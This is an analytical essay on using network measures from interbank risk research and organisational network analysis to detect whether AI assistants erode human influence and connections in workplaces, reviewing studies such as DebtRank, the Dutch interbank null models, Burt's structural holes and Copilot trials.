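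Banks lend to each other every day to cover short-term needs. If one fails, its creditors lose what they lent, and a creditor with little capital may fail too. Checking banks one at a time misses this, because a bank that looks safe may depend on a risky borrower. According to *Reduction of Systemic Risk by Means of Pigouvian Taxation*, central banks had no metric for any aspect of these connections at the peak of the financial crisis, and data on who lent to whom were scarce. The international Basel III rules now recommend extra capital for systemically important banks, those whose failure could bring down others. *Identifying Systemically Important Companies by Using the Credit Network* notes that researchers have since proposed several measures for finding such banks, most related to centrality.

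### DebtRank

Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, introduced one of these measures. A bank's DebtRank is the fraction of the economic value in a network that its failure would put at risk, not counting its own. The impact of bank *i* on bank *j* is

*Wᵢⱼ* = min(1, *Aⱼᵢ* / *Eⱼ*)

where *Aⱼᵢ* is the amount *j* has lent to *i* and *Eⱼ* is *j*'s capital, the buffer that absorbs its losses. Each bank has a level of distress *h* between 0 and 1, where 1 means failure. A bank that becomes distressed adds *W* times its own distress to each of its creditors in the next round, and after that it passes on nothing more. When the process stops, the calculation weights each bank's distress by *v*, its share of all lending in the network, and subtracts the distress that was there at the start.

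Suppose three banks have the following loans and capital, in millions.

| | Bank X | Bank Y | Bank Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Loans to other banks | 10 to Y | 40 to X, 20 to Z | 30 to Y |
| Share of all lending (*v*) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| DebtRank | 0.435 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

If X fails, Y loses 40 of its 80 in capital, so its distress is 0.5. Z has lent Y 30 against capital of 50, so Y's impact on Z is 0.6 and Z's distress is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Y has also lent Z 20, a quarter of Y's capital, so Y's distress rises by 0.25 × 0.3 to 0.575. Y has already passed on distress once, so the process ends. With weights of 0.6 for Y and 0.3 for Z, X's DebtRank is 0.6 × 0.575 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.435.

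Y is the largest lender and the only bank between the other two, so it has all the betweenness. X has none, yet its failure does the most damage to others. (Part of the reason is that DebtRank leaves out the failed bank's own value. With that included, Y would come first.)

Letting banks pass on distress only once keeps the calculation from looping, but it can understate losses. *DebtRank* (Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues, 2015), a later paper with the same main title, lets banks pass on every new loss, which raises X's figure from 0.435 to 0.459. For 183 European banks, this correction made estimated losses 1.3 to 1.7 times as large, depending on the year.

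The corrected version also has a simple stability test, based on a matrix of what each bank has lent to each other bank, divided by the lender's capital. Shocks fade if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1 in absolute value, but if it is above 1, any shock grows until at least one bank fails. The eigenvalue is 0.63 for the three banks, and it would reach 1 if all three lost 37% of their capital, even if their loans stayed the same.

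An AI equivalent of DebtRank would divide what people get from an assistant by what they could do without it. By this measure, staff who gradually forget how to do a task become more dependent even if they ask the assistant as many questions as before. The comparison is limited because DebtRank measures what happens when a node fails, whereas much of the worry about AI concerns systems that keep working and make more and more of the decisions people used to make.

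Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to the 22 institutions that borrowed most from the US Federal Reserve's emergency programmes. Average DebtRank rose from 0.08 early in the crisis to 0.52 at its peak, when many of these institutions could each have affected more than 70% of the value in the network. The correlation between DebtRank and a bank's size was always below 0.4. Battiston and colleagues also report that DebtRank gave a clear signal well before the peak, while three other measures did not.

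This early signal is weaker evidence for network measures than it looks. Loans between the banks were confidential, so Battiston and colleagues used the banks' shareholdings in one another at the end of 2007 as a stand-in, and scaled up the impacts as the banks' market value fell. The links therefore stayed the same throughout. They determined how far each fall in value would spread, but DebtRank rose because share prices fell.

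### Null models and the Dutch interbank market

An analyst looking for warning signs in the links themselves needs to know what pattern of links would be normal. A null model provides this baseline by generating random networks that share chosen features with the real one. The analyst then expresses the difference between the real network and the random ones as a z-score, which is the observed value minus the average across the random networks, divided by their standard deviation. A z-score above 2 or below -2 is unusual.

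The simplest null model keeps only the density of links. If *N* banks have *L* links, each possible link exists with the same probability, *L* / (*N*(*N* − 1)). A stricter one, the configuration model, also keeps each bank's number of borrowers and lenders. It gives every bank one number for lending, *xᵢ*, and one for borrowing, *yᵢ*, and sets the probability that *i* lends to *j* at

*pᵢⱼ* = *xᵢyⱼ* / (1 + *xᵢyⱼ*)

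A computer then adjusts the numbers until each bank has, on average, as many borrowers and lenders as it does in reality. The links are otherwise as random as possible.

The two models can lead to opposite conclusions. In a hypothetical market, ten large banks each have about 29 borrowers and 29 lenders, and ninety small banks have about three of each. The density model predicts about 17 pairs of banks that lend to each other. The configuration model predicts about 85, because large banks have so many links that they often lend to each other by chance. If the real market has 50 such pairs, mutual lending is far more common than the density model predicts but far less common than the configuration model predicts.

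Something like this happened in the Netherlands. The country's roughly 100 banks reported their larger exposures to one another every quarter from 1998 to 2008. The number of banks, the number of links and the density did not change significantly when the crisis came. Compared with the density model, mutual lending was well above the expected level for ten years, then dropped abruptly in 2008 to about the level of a random network. This drop confirms the crisis but gives no advance warning of it. Compared with the configuration model, the z-scores for mutual lending were small and steady until the end of 2004. Mutual lending fell below the expected level at the start of 2005 and then moved further below it for three years until the crisis.

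Comparison with a third null model, which also keeps each bank's number of mutual links, reveals an even earlier anomaly, an unusual number of three-bank loops between 2000 and 2004. In these loops each bank lent to the next and none lent back, so no bank could easily see that its risk might return to it.

Three years' notice would be valuable, but the pattern comes from one country and one crisis, and the analysis was done after the crisis. The fall in mutual lending also has a harmless explanation. Banks often offset an old contract by taking out a new one in the opposite direction, and they have less need to do so in calm years. A supervisor who saw the change in 2005 could reasonably have read it as a sign of calm.

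The warning also disappears if the supervisor has only partial data. When lending between individual banks is unknown, analysts often estimate it from each bank's totals by spreading the links as evenly as the totals allow, a method called maximum entropy. If the totals are each bank's numbers of borrowers and lenders, the estimate is the configuration model itself, so the difference between the two is zero by construction, whatever the banks are doing. A company that knows how many messages each employee and each AI assistant sent, but not to whom, has the same problem.

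*The multiplex structure of interbank networks* (Bargigli, di Iasio and colleagues, 2013) compared the Dutch result with Italian data from 2008 to 2012 and found that, unlike in the Netherlands, mutual lending stayed above the configuration model's prediction throughout. The overnight market had 1,265 reciprocated links in 2008, compared with a predicted 855, and 1,033 in 2012, compared with a predicted 677. Some of these links may be accounts that banks hold with one another to settle customers' payments, which do not reflect a decision to lend. The Italian data also begin only at the end of 2008, so they can't show whether mutual lending had fallen before the crisis. They do show that a banking system can be in trouble without mutual lending being low.

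Anyone who applies null models to AI has to choose which network features to keep, and the model that worked best for Dutch banks could be the wrong one. In stage 3 of the invented office, the assistant has eight links and every person has one. The star is the only network with these numbers of links, so under a null model that keeps them, an office in which no two people talk to each other looks normal. Under the density model, the assistant would stand out, but so would any busy receptionist. Comparing the office with its own records from before the assistant arrived avoids this problem, if those records exist.

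### Networks inferred from behaviour

When records of lending are unavailable, analysts often infer links between banks from share prices. In *Interconnectedness in the interbank market*, Brunetti, Harris and colleagues (2019) compared a network inferred this way with actual lending in Europe from 2006 to 2012. For 54 listed banks, they drew a link from one bank to another if the first bank's past share returns helped to predict the second's. Their lending data were trades among 212 banks, including those 54, on the electronic platform e-MID.

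| | January 2006 to August 2007 | September 2008 to April 2009 | April 2009 to December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible links present, share returns | 4.2% | 10.6% | 12.6% |
| Possible links present, lending | 6.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Banks in the largest group that can all reach one another, share returns | 34% | 71% | 77% |
| Banks in the largest group that can all reach one another, lending | 48% | 24% | 18% |

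During the crisis, the banks' share prices moved together more because investors were reacting to the same bad news about all of them. Meanwhile, the banks lent to each other less because they were hoarding cash. Some of the fall in lending may reflect banks moving their business elsewhere, since e-MID handled only about a sixth of unsecured lending in the euro area and the average number of banks trading on it each day fell from 129 to 69.

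Brunetti and colleagues conclude that lending networks forecast liquidity problems and share-price networks forecast financial crises. In their test, the lending network was better at predicting retail sales, a survey of purchasing managers, and the interest rates on Greek, Portuguese and Spanish government bonds relative to German ones. The share-price network was much better at predicting a gap between interest rates used to gauge the banking system's health. But the test covered only the fifteen months from January 2009, after Lehman Brothers had failed, so it provides little evidence about whether either network would have predicted the start of the crisis.

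The same divergence could easily arise with AI. An analyst without message logs might infer a network by linking employees whose reports use similar wording or reach similar conclusions. Once everyone drafts with the same assistant, their reports will probably become more alike even if they stop talking to each other. The inferred network would then become denser even though employees were communicating less, and an organisation that relied on it would wrongly conclude that its staff were working together more closely.

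### Several networks at once

Banks make several types of contract with each other, and each type forms its own network among the same banks. Network scientists call the set of networks a multiplex and each network a layer. Bargigli and colleagues divided Italian interbank lending into five layers by how long a loan ran and whether the borrower had put up collateral.

A link between two banks in one layer did not reliably predict a link between them in another. The overlap between two layers is the number of links found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. Among banks active in both layers, it was typically 15% to 20%. Between the overnight market and any other layer, it was never much above 30%. The overnight market's overlap with itself a year later was 61% to 71%.

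The combined network closely resembled the overnight market but barely resembled the other layers. This was partly because the overnight layer contained 83% of all linked pairs in 2008, though only 31% of the money, so an analyst who merged the layers and counted links was mostly looking at overnight loans. Much of the research on interbank lending had used either the overnight market or the combined network.

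Aarab, Gottron and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with better data in *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network*. They built a multiplex network of the euro area's largest banking groups from records that the European Central Bank (ECB) and other authorities now collect, including a register of individual loans that started only in 2018. They found that the most central banks differ between layers, and that merging the layers can misidentify which banks are systemically important in a particular market.

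An office network has layers too, such as email, chat, shared documents and approvals. Approvals are rare compared with messages, so a network that merged these layers would mostly show who messages whom. If AI took over the approvals, measures of the merged network might barely change.

Both groups also had to decide what counts as one bank. In the Italian data, more than 80% of lending took place between subsidiaries of the same group, so Bargigli and colleagues treated each group as a single node. AI systems raise the same question, and the answer can matter more than any other choice. In stage 2 of the office, the human share of betweenness is 20% if the assistant is one node. If the analyst instead records eight assistants, each linked only to its owner, none of them lies between any two people and the human share is 100%. One node seems right if the assistants draw on a common memory.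 Eight nodes seem right if they share only the underlying model, but the network would then not show that all eight are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Network measures in early-warning models

Economists already had models that predict banking crises from credit growth, house prices, government debt and similar figures. In the ECB working paper *Interconnectedness of the banking sector as a vulnerability to crises*, Peltonen, Rancan and Sarlin (2015) tested whether network measures improve such a model. They divided each of 14 European countries into seven sectors, such as banks, households and government, and linked the sectors by their financial claims on one another. They added the centrality of each country's banking sector (degree, betweenness and closeness) to a model that estimates the chance of a crisis within the next 24 months. More central banking sectors had a higher risk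 of crisis.

The model was tested on the whole period from 2000 to 2012 and in "quasi real time", where the model at each date uses almost only data from before that date. Accuracy here is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen pre-crisis quarter than to a randomly chosen calm one, so guessing would score 0.5. Usefulness is the model's benefit to a policymaker as a percentage of what a perfect model would offer. The figures below assume the policymaker gives missed crises four times the weight of false alarms.

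| | Without network measures | With network measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, whole period | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy, quasi real time | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Usefulness, whole period | 23% | 49% |
| Usefulness, quasi real time | 50% | 51% |
| Pre-crisis quarters detected, quasi real time | 76 of 96 | 71 of 96 |
| False alarms, quasi real time | 102 of 366 | 80 of 366 |

The gain in accuracy is modest but similar in both tests. The gain in usefulness almost disappears in quasi real time, where the network measures prevent 22 false alarms but miss five more pre-crisis quarters. That gain returns if the policymaker weights missed crises nine times as heavily as false alarms, with usefulness rising from 32% to 63%. People who regard a loss of human influence as irreversible would presumably choose a weight at least that high.

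There are two reasons to treat these results with caution. First, the eleven countries that had a crisis all entered it between mid-2007 and the end of 2008, so the 96 pre-crisis quarters are closer to one event seen from eleven places than to 96 separate tests. Second, Peltonen and colleagues had no full record of claims between sectors within a country, so they estimated these by maximum entropy, the method that erases the Dutch warning. Links estimated this way contain little information beyond each sector's totals, and some of the improvement may come from the size of the banking sector's balance sheet rather than its position in the network. When they used only the lending between countries' banking sectors, for which they had real data, usefulness over the whole period was 38%.

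Newer studies suggest that network indicators work better for some crises than for others. *Systemic Risk Radar* (2025) combines several kinds of links between financial assets to predict market crashes. Its warning scores rose gradually before the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis, but only spiked irregularly for COVID-19, because the cause came from outside the markets. *Identifying dynamical network markers of financial market instability* (2026) applies a theory of sudden transitions to trading records from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. It reports that the resulting index can warn of large price movements within days, but needs more work before it can be used in practice.

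Gradual disempowerment, if it happens as Kulveit and colleagues describe, should resemble the slow build-up before the 2008 financial crisis more than the arrival of a virus. But a company can replace a whole department's work with AI in the week a better model comes out, and its network would show no warning sign beforehand.

### Loss of influence has no date

Researchers score early-warning models against a list of dated crises. Even for banks, drawing up that list takes some judgement. Peltonen and colleagues used a database that combines dates from earlier research with the views of experts in each country. The experts could still date the start of a crisis to a particular quarter, because banks had failed or governments had rescued them.

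Human influence can shrink for years without any such event. An analyst then has no pre-crisis quarters to compare with calm ones, and so cannot count hits or false alarms. The turn in Dutch lending in 2005 looks like a warning only because of the 2008 crisis. Suppose the human share of betweenness in a ministry falls by half over three years and no crisis follows. The fall might be a false alarm, an early sign of a later crisis, or already the loss of influence that the ministry wanted to prevent.

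Choosing a threshold poses the same difficulty. Peltonen and colleagues could set theirs by weighing past missed cases against past false alarms, and a supervisor who dislikes the result can change the weights and see what would have happened. For AI, somebody would have to decide in advance how low a human share is too low, with no record of earlier cases in which people lost control at, say, 40% or kept it at 20%.

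Smaller events with known dates, such as a day-long outage of an AI assistant, could fill part of the gap. An organisation could see which work stops and compare this with the predictions from a measure like DebtRank. This would be a fair test of how much people depend on the assistant but a poor test of its influence, because an office may manage without the assistant for a day and still follow its advice the rest of the time.

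## Organisational network analysis before generative AI

Organisational network analysis maps who works with, asks or informs whom. Researchers have long used records of pay, appraisals and promotions to check whether a person's position in the network is associated with success. Nearly all companies keep such records, but few have had a crisis with a known date that a network measure could have predicted. Researchers have also found that the map depends a good deal on the method used to draw it, and in one large study they used a company's logs to detect a change in its network.

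### Surveys and logs

In a network survey, employees name the colleagues with whom they have a particular relation, such as those they ask for advice, or pick them from a staff list. Further questions usually cover how often they are in contact, and sometimes whether those colleagues also deal with one another. Researchers can measure whichever relation they ask about, but a survey takes up everyone's time, so most organisations run only one or a few.

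Logs provide network data without requiring anyone to answer questions. A mail server records the sender, recipients and time of every message, a chat system records much the same information, and a calendar shows who attends the same meetings. These datasets can be very large. Quintane and Kleinbaum, in *Connections* (2011), cite a sample of more than 30,000 employees who exchanged up to 1.28 million emails in a day.

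The analyst then has to turn these events into edges. In their study of a childcare agency, Quintane and Kleinbaum dropped messages with more than four recipients, which removed less than 7% of the emails. They counted a single remaining email in three months as an edge. A shorter period would have missed colleagues who rarely write to each other, and a longer one would have kept contacts that had already ended. Some patterns also mean less in email than in a survey. People often reply out of politeness, so emails in both directions are weaker evidence of a close relationship than two people naming each other. Administrative assistants tend to have a high degree because their job is to coordinate other people.

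*Possibly of interest*, a mailing-list note about a paper on such data, points out that merging months of messages into one network can also create connections that never existed. If Sam wrote to Tara in January and Ruth wrote to Sam in March, the merged network contains a path from Ruth to Tara, even though Sam's message was sent too early to pass on anything from Ruth's.

### Managers who bridge groups

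In 2001, new leaders at a large American electronics company wanted to learn quickly how the 673 managers in its supply chain actually worked together. They also expected a map of the informal organisation to help them plan and explain their strategy. *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) reports the resulting web survey, in which managers named the people they discussed supply-chain issues with.

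The map showed that managers in different business units hardly spoke to each other. Only 15 of the 514 connections among 89 senior managers directly joined people in different units. Most of the rest were inside a unit or went to headquarters. Without the headquarters staff, the average path between these managers grew from 3.2 steps to 5.2.

The survey also asked each manager for one change that would improve the supply chain, and 455 proposed one. Two senior executives rated the value of each idea from 1 to 5 without seeing who had written it. Burt compared the ratings with each manager's constraint, which was measured on a scale up to 100 and is low for people whose contacts belong to separate groups.

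| Constraint on the manager | Average rating of the idea | Ideas that both judges dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 45 | 2.4 | 14% |
| 46 to 71 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 72 to 100 | 1.5 | 43% |

Burt then adjusted for job rank, role, age, education, business unit, location and the length and order of the ideas. In that model, a manager with half the constraint of another had an idea rated about half a point higher. Senior managers' ideas got higher ratings on average, but this difference disappeared once the model included constraint. All the factors together explained only 15% of the variation in ratings, so a manager's constraint is a poor guide to the value of any single idea.

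Managers with lower constraint also had better career outcomes. With age held constant, a manager with a constraint of 10 had a 68% chance of a promotion or an above-average raise in the following year, compared with 28% for a manager with a constraint of 100. Salary was strongly related to constraint only in the senior ranks. Each extra point of constraint was associated with about $690 less in salary for directors and vice presidents, but only $7 less for managers in the lowest rank, which is not statistically different from zero.

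Burt also tried three centrality measures, based on how many people named a manager, how prominent those people were, and how near the manager was to everyone else. All three were strongly related to salary when Burt left job rank out of the model, but none helped explain salary once he included rank, because the most central managers in this company were mostly the senior ones.

### Cause or consequence

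Connecting separate groups may help managers succeed, but successful managers may also acquire more varied contacts. Directors and vice presidents had an average of 12.6 discussion partners, compared with 3.4 for managers in the lowest rank, and their jobs probably account for some of the difference. The promotions in Burt's data came after the survey, which slightly favours the first explanation, but colleagues in other units may have sought out managers who were already expected to rise.

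Ability could also produce both the contacts and the ideas. Burt could partly check this because 114 of the managers had grades from the company's leadership programme. Managers with low constraint got better grades, but the grades did not predict the ratings of their ideas once Burt took constraint into account. A bias in the judging is harder to exclude. Both judges ran large business units and may have favoured ideas about coordinating across units, which bridging managers were more likely to have. Burt doubts this explanation but accepts that only an experiment could settle it. On causation in general, Burt writes that networks do not act but are a context for action.

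Good ideas also had little effect on the company. Ten months later, Burt asked the new head of supply-chain operations about 100 of the ideas, including all the best-rated ones. The new head knew of only 16 managers who had tried to win support for their idea. Most managers who discussed their ideas had done so with colleagues they were already close to. Low constraint therefore predicted who would have a promising idea much better than it predicted any change in how the company worked. The worry about AI concerns influence over how institutions work.

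### What people report and what they do

Burt's map is based on what managers said about their own contacts. In a series of studies that began in the 1970s, researchers compared such reports with observed communication in groups that included a student fraternity, amateur radio operators and a research firm. Bernard, Killworth and Sailer concluded in *Informant Accuracy In Social Network Data V* that "what people say about their communications bears no resemblance to their behavior". They could not predict which contacts people would forget or wrongly claim.

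Quintane and Kleinbaum recalculated four of the older comparisons and found correlations between 0.29 and 0.46 for whether a pair was in contact, so it is too strong to say that reported and observed contacts bear "no resemblance". Other researchers had also found closer agreement using different methods. In the childcare agency, where Quintane and Kleinbaum had both a survey and email logs for 23 office staff, the correlation was 0.35. The staff reported 106 relations and the email log contained 168, so this correlation implies that about 69 appeared in both. Roughly a third of the reported relations were missing from the log, and well over half of the email relations went unreported.

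Some of this gap is to be expected, since people also talk in person and are unlikely to report a colleague they emailed once in three months. The email network was also so much denser than the survey network that the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.73, even if every reported relation had appeared in the email log. But compared with the log, staff also systematically overstated their ties to senior people and understated those to colleagues who were distant in the building or the organisation. Quintane and Kleinbaum recommend surveys for studying how people perceive their relations, and logs for studying how information flows.

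*Forgetting in the recall-based elicitation of personal and social networks* (Brewer, 2000) reviewed the literature and found that people seem more likely to forget weak ties than strong ones. Ties between groups are often weak, so a survey can miss some of the bridges that matter most in Burt's theory. Logs include weak ties, but also a great deal of trivial traffic. *Human Communication Dynamics in Digital Footsteps* (Wuchty and Uzzi, 2011) compared several methods of using email to identify the contacts people report, and found that they predicted those contacts about equally well.

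Because of these biases, a survey would probably be slow to show that people were turning to AI instead of colleagues. Someone who used to ask a senior colleague for advice every week and now asks an AI assistant may well keep naming that colleague for some time. Logs should show the change sooner. A survey could still be a useful second source, because if people keep reporting a tie after the messages have stopped, they may not have noticed losing it.

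### Microsoft's move to remote work

The main precedent for detecting structural change from logs comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Microsoft told its staff to work from home. In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz and colleagues followed about 61,000 of the company's US employees from December 2019 to June 2020, using records of their email, calendars, messages and calls.

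Comparing the months before and after the move to remote work would have mixed its effects with those of school closures, lockdowns and stress. Yang and colleagues therefore used a comparison group of employees who had already worked remotely before the pandemic, and who lived through the same events without changing where they worked. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in this group from the change among the newly remote. Suppose the newly remote go from ten contacts in other groups to seven, a loss of three, while those who were already remote go from eight to seven, a loss of one. The estimated effect of the move home is then a loss of two contacts.

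This comparison works only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. A brief by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021) plots the groups over time and reports that the trends support this assumption. The shift to remote work also affected the comparison group, because its members' colleagues had all gone home. The study therefore distinguishes the effect of working remotely from the effect of having all one's colleagues work remotely.

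Yang and colleagues found that the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups fell by about 25% (a fall from 20% to 15%, for example). Employees also had fewer ties that bridged structural holes, and spent less time on the bridging ties they kept. They spent fewer hours in meetings and had fewer real-time conversations. According to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?*, the researchers warn that fewer discussions between different parts of a company could reduce access to new information. That would fit Burt's findings, but a record of who spent time with whom does not measure the quality of anyone's ideas.

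### From people-only maps to AI

The Microsoft study shows that logs can reveal a weakening of human ties within months, while most of the ties still exist. The study had records from before the change, a comparison group, and a measure of how much time people spent on each tie. A count of ties would have missed that people were spending less time on the remaining bridges. An organisation that wants to detect the same change after introducing AI would need all three, and it can't collect the earlier records afterwards.

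AI's effect on networks is harder to isolate than that of remote work. Microsoft's staff were required to work from home and switched almost at once, on a known date. Employees adopt an AI assistant gradually and often by choice, so those who use it most may differ from the others in ways that also affect their contacts.

The comparison group can also fail, because a change in one person's ties changes other people's ties too. Suppose that in the invented office only D's team gets an assistant, and D then contacts E, on the other team, half as often. E's contact with D also halves, although E has no assistant. Contact between the teams falls equally for both, so comparing them shows no effect. An organisation could reduce this problem by comparing whole offices that seldom deal with each other.

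The larger difference is that the older maps contained only people. On such a map, a company whose staff turn to an AI assistant can look as siloed as Microsoft did in 2020, even if the assistant still carries information between departments. An analyst has to add the AI system as a node to tell the two cases apart.

Nobody has established that the older findings apply once that node is added. When the invented office installs its assistant, constraint falls for all eight people, and a simple reading of Burt would predict better ideas from everyone. But the bridging managers in Burt's study benefited from hearing things their colleagues had not heard. As Burt puts it, an idea that is mundane in one group can be a valuable insight in another. If everyone consults the same assistant, nobody has that advantage, and constraint may no longer predict whose ideas stand out.

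## What happened to workplace networks when AI assistants arrived

Several companies have given AI assistants to some of their staff as an experiment, and researchers have studied other companies through usage logs and surveys. The findings seem to conflict, largely because the studies counted different things as contact. In one randomised trial, employees with an assistant gained contacts, but according to accounts of a study of software developers, collaboration fell by nearly 80%. The 80% figure is also doubtful for other reasons.

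### Two randomised trials

A trial at a European technology services firm comes closest to measuring the effect of AI on a network. In *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 316 employees from 42 teams either to use an AI assistant that could draw on the firm's records or to work as before. After three months, those with the assistant were significantly more central in the firm's collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks. HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* gives the average change in degree.

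| Ties gained per person | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Knowledge sharing | 5.2 | 0.8 |

These figures also suggest that most new collaboration ties were between people who both had the assistant. A new tie between someone with the assistant and someone without it adds one to both groups' totals. So if the groups were equal in size, and people without the assistant did not lose touch with one another, at most 1.1 of the 7.8 new ties crossed between the groups. That leaves at least 6.7, or 86%, within the group that had the assistant.

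The cause is less clear. Büchsenschuss and colleagues suggest that the assistant freed up time for collaboration and made employees more valuable as sources of knowledge. Another version of their abstract, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, replaces the first reason with the idea that the assistant makes collaboration easier by acting as a translator. The rollout itself may be a simpler explanation. According to HCL Review, the firm's leaders promoted the assistant and the firm ran training sessions. People who attend the same training and try the same new tool have a reason to talk to each other, and that reason may not last.

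The two abstracts also differ on whether the researchers randomly assigned whole teams or individual members. Teammates affect one another's ties, so if the researchers assigned whole teams, the trial has 42 independent units instead of 316, and the results are less certain than the number of employees implies.

Specialists, who worked in technical support, gained more in the knowledge network than generalists, who worked in sales, but generalists had the larger increase in completed projects. HCL Review suggests that an assistant can take over some of the routine information sharing that generalists do but cannot easily replace a specialist's expertise. If so, the people who connect different groups gain least in the network from the assistant. Betweenness is meant to detect when such people lose their role.

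However, the reported gains are in degree, and betweenness can fall when degree rises. Suppose C gets to know F and B gets to know G in stage 1 of the invented office, before there is an assistant. The average number of contacts rises from 3.25 to 3.75, but total betweenness falls from 24 to 14 because fewer people need a go-between. "More central" in the trial therefore means that employees had more direct contacts, which doesn't show whether anyone depended on them to reach others.

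*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of them received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. Over six months, workers who received it spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the others. Those who used it in more than half of the weeks spent an estimated 3.6 fewer hours a week, a 31% reduction. Time in meetings did not change significantly. Dillon and colleagues conclude that workers first changed the habits they could change alone, and that habits requiring coordination with colleagues changed less.

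A 2026 revision of the paper gives a smaller time saving for users. According to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week on email*, users saved about two hours a week in the second half of the trial, while the average for everyone offered the tool was 1.4 hours. The two versions are compatible because the later one counts anyone who used the tool at all as a user. That group was 80% of workers, and many of them used the tool only occasionally.

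People can spend less time on email without having less contact with each other. Dillon and colleagues measured how long people had emails open. If Copilot summarises a thread of thirty messages, a worker may spend two minutes on it instead of ten, but the mail server still records thirty messages between the same people. Every network measure calculated from that log would stay the same, even though the worker now learns what colleagues think from the assistant's summary. This mild form of intermediation may account for part of the time saved.

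The lack of change in meetings is also hard to interpret. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) suggests two possible explanations. If AI summaries make meetings more useful, workers may move more of their work into meetings instead of attending fewer. Most colleagues also had no access to Copilot, since each firm could buy at most 300 licences, and the median worker in the trial had one close coworker with it. Workers with more such coworkers behaved much like the rest, which is some evidence against limited access as the explanation, but the trial could not show what happens when everyone has an assistant.

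The European trial may come closer to that situation, but it took place in a single firm. Across the 66 firms in the Microsoft trial, the average worker with access used Copilot in 6% to 75% of weeks, depending on the firm. A worker's firm predicted their use better than their industry or earlier working habits did. A network effect found in one firm may therefore be much weaker in another.

### Usage logs

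Trials show what an assistant causes, but they usually cover few people or a short time. Usage logs cover more people over longer periods, but the comparisons are less reliable. Counts and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft Research, compared changes in the use of Microsoft 365 over time. They found that heavy AI use, meaning more than 100 uses in 20 weeks, was associated with 21.2% more actions in productivity software and 7.1% more in communication software, according to Collab365's *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions shows how people really use workplace AI*.

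The same change can look like a gain or a loss in communication, depending on whether a study reports counts or shares. Suppose a worker used to perform 100 productivity actions and 100 communication actions a week, and now performs 121 and 107. The worker communicates more than before, but communication has fallen from 50% to 47% of the total. In a study that reported only shares, this would look like a move away from colleagues. The count doesn't show how many people received the extra messages, so it can rise while the worker's degree, the number of people they communicate with, stays the same. This happens when a worker writes more often to the same three colleagues.

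Even a log of who contacts whom could show opposing effects on Burt's constraint, a measure of how much a worker's network limits their freedom to act. Gaining contacts who did not know one another would tend to lower constraint, while spending more time with a few close colleagues would tend to raise it. If workers did both, their constraint could rise or fall overall.

All log studies have to account for differences between AI users and other people. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined who took up AI coding tools at Microsoft in early 2026. Engineers' odds of trying GitHub's command-line tool were up to 54% higher when colleagues who reviewed their code used it, 82% higher when their manager did, and more than three times as high when over a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager did. This may be because people copy their colleagues or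 because people in the same part of a company do similar work.

People's AI use depends on their workplace networks, which makes it hard to measure how AI use changes those networks. An engineer who deals with many colleagues has more chances to hear about a new tool, so heavy users could have more contacts even if the tool had no effect on anybody's ties. Comparing each person's contacts before and after adoption removes fixed differences between people. It doesn't help if people take up AI just as they join a new project, because the project would increase both their AI use and their contacts.

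*New employee Copilot usage* (Vorvoreanu, Graham and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 125 Microsoft interns it studied tended to feel better socialised into the company if they used Copilot more often. The same caution applies here, because the interns described their own experience, and those who settled in quickly may have been keener to try the company's product.

### The fall of nearly 80%

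GitHub, a platform where programmers share and develop code, opened its AI tool GitHub Copilot to the general public in June 2022. It gave free access to maintainers of popular open-source projects, using a secret ranking with a cut-off to choose them. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2025) compares maintainers just above and just below the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. These maintainers should be much alike, so a sudden difference at the cut-off is probably an effect of the free access.

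Maintainers with free access to Copilot spent a share of their activity on coding that was 5.4 percentage points higher, and a share on project management, such as reviewing other people's code, that was 10 points lower. They also had 17 fewer collaborators on average, against a baseline of 22, a difference of 79%. Eastwood reported in *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time* that developers using Copilot had cut their peer collaborations by nearly 80%. LaMontagne explained in *Beyond Productivity* that developers with a problem turned to Copilot instead of asking their peers.

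But the study measured a running average of the number of other people a developer interacts with in public projects, not how many people each developer stopped talking to. Hoffmann and colleagues read the fall as a move from larger projects to smaller ones. If a developer spends one week in a project with 40 others and the next in a new project with two, the average drops from 40 to 21, even though the developer may still be on good terms with all 40. Such moves could well have been common, since maintainers with free access also tried about 15 more new projects than the others.

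The percentage also depends on the statistical model. When Hoffmann and colleagues controlled for differences in experience, followers and similar characteristics, the estimated fall was 49%. The loss changed little, from 17 collaborators to 15, but the baseline rose from 22 to 30. News reports used the larger percentage.

A more serious problem is that too few people used the tool to account for so large a fall. Near the cut-off, only about 16% of maintainers who qualified for free access used Copilot in the first year, compared with 10% of those who did not qualify. On average, those who qualified used it on nine days. To explain the whole difference, the 16% would have had to start with about four-fifths of everyone's collaborators and lose all of them. The reported fall in project management is also too large. If 16% of people with average habits stopped it completely, its average share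 would fall by six to seven percentage points, less than the reported ten.

A user who withdraws from a project also reduces the contacts of colleagues who never used Copilot. This could explain some of this gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Hoffmann and colleagues found no sign that maintainers had manipulated the ranking, and checked that characteristics such as followers did not jump at the cut-off. Even so, something other than Copilot use probably contributed to the difference in collaborators.

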